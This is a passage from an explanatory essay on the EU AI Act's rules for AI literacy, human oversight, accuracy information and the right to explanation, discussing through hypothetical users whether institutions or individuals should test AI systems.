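| Article 13 (information) | Suppliers of high-risk systems must give users clear instructions, including tested accuracy | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14 (human oversight) | Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
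| Article 86 (explanation) | Organisations must explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026 |

High-risk systems include those that Annex III of the Act lists by use, such as judging creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and grading students. The earlier of the two dates applies to these systems. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

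Article 4 used to require organisations to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. It now requires them to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but they needn't guarantee any particular level for any individual. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rule was changed because strict duties didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. Formal enforcement of the literacy rule began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

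In practice, an employer now has to document its staff training but doesn't have to certify that anyone is competent, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence And Human Resources In The EU* explains that, before the change, the Commission's AI Office had advised that giving staff the instructions for use might not be enough, particularly if the instructions were too technical. A program that sorts repair requests may well not count as high-risk. If it doesn't, Article 4 is the only one of these rules that would help the housing officer. Article 4 doesn't cover her tenants or anyone who uses a chatbot at home.

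Article 14 is much closer to the list of skills. It requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The supplier must enable the overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. They must also be able to interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26(2) adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

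These requirements are sensible, and the accuracy figures required by Article 13 would give overseers a starting point. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. An employer could train its staff and document everything without ever finding out whether the staff notice when the system is wrong. A simple way to check would be to plant a few known errors among the outputs.

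Article 86 applies to people like the loan applicant. If a bank uses a high-risk system to reach a decision that significantly affects her, and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. She doesn't get access to the model, and the article includes no method for checking that the explanation is faithful.

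It is also unclear when she can start using this right. The amending law kept Article 86's original start date, 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system until then. She could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted the right to start later.

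She may not need to win that argument, because data-protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide that right. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. That would be a contrasting case like the one the housing officer used, except that the company would produce it.

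### Whether institutions should do the evaluating

Passengers don't inspect an aircraft's engines before they board, and patients don't run trials of their own medicines. One could reasonably argue that people shouldn't have to test the AI systems they use either. On this view, teaching millions of people to test AI systems is a poor substitute for having a few competent institutions test them properly, and it lets companies blame users for failures they couldn't have prevented.

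To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, someone has to check about 460 outputs. Doing the same for each of ten groups of tenants takes about 4,600. An auditor can check that many, and can also examine the test data and run thousands of contrasting cases, but the housing officer has other work to do. The loan applicant sees only one decision, so she can't take a sample.

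Adding a human overseer can even make decisions worse. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. An overseer catches half of the 100 errors, but also overrides 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions. The final number of errors is

50 + 99 = 149

which is about half as many again as the system would have made by itself. A company that wants to know whether its overseers help has to measure the person and the system together. Individual overseers can't discover this from their own impressions, since they will remember the errors they caught and may never hear about the ones they introduced.

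But institutions can't check every use of a model either. An engine does one job, while people use a language model for thousands of tasks, most of which nobody has tested. Last year's audit doesn't cover this year's model, or kinds of input it didn't include, such as a village's handwritten letters. Often only the user knows that a case is unusual.

Users can also find failures that auditors didn't think to look for. If 200 housing offices each checked 30 random requests, each office would catch only one or two errors. Together they would have 6,000 checked outputs, enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about half a percentage point and to notice that handwriting is a problem everywhere. Somebody would have to collect the reports, and officers would have to choose requests at random instead of sending in only the worst mistakes.

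In 2026, European lawmakers disagreed about who should be responsible for AI literacy. *EU AI Act* (Aholainen, 2026) describes how the Commission proposed to move the main responsibility from organisations to itself and the member states. The Council supported the proposal, but the European Parliament and data-protection authorities objected that organisations should keep a direct duty. The final law requires organisations to support their staff's literacy, and requires the Commission and member states to help organisations do so.

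That compromise settles who should teach people but leaves open who should test the systems. There is a strong case for institutions doing most of the testing, because they have access to the systems and can check enough outputs. An employer that buys a model should be able to give its staff the results in a form they can use, such as "wrong about 2% of typed requests and 32% of handwritten ones". The housing officer could then spend her time on the handwritten letters and on reporting anything new, instead of working out the error rate herself.

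The applicant depends on institutions even more. An auditor can find out whether the bank's model is accurate and whether it uses postcodes to refuse people. But only the applicant knows that she has repaid the debt on her record, so she still needs an explanation that mentions the debt, and she needs someone at the bank with the authority to correct the mistake.
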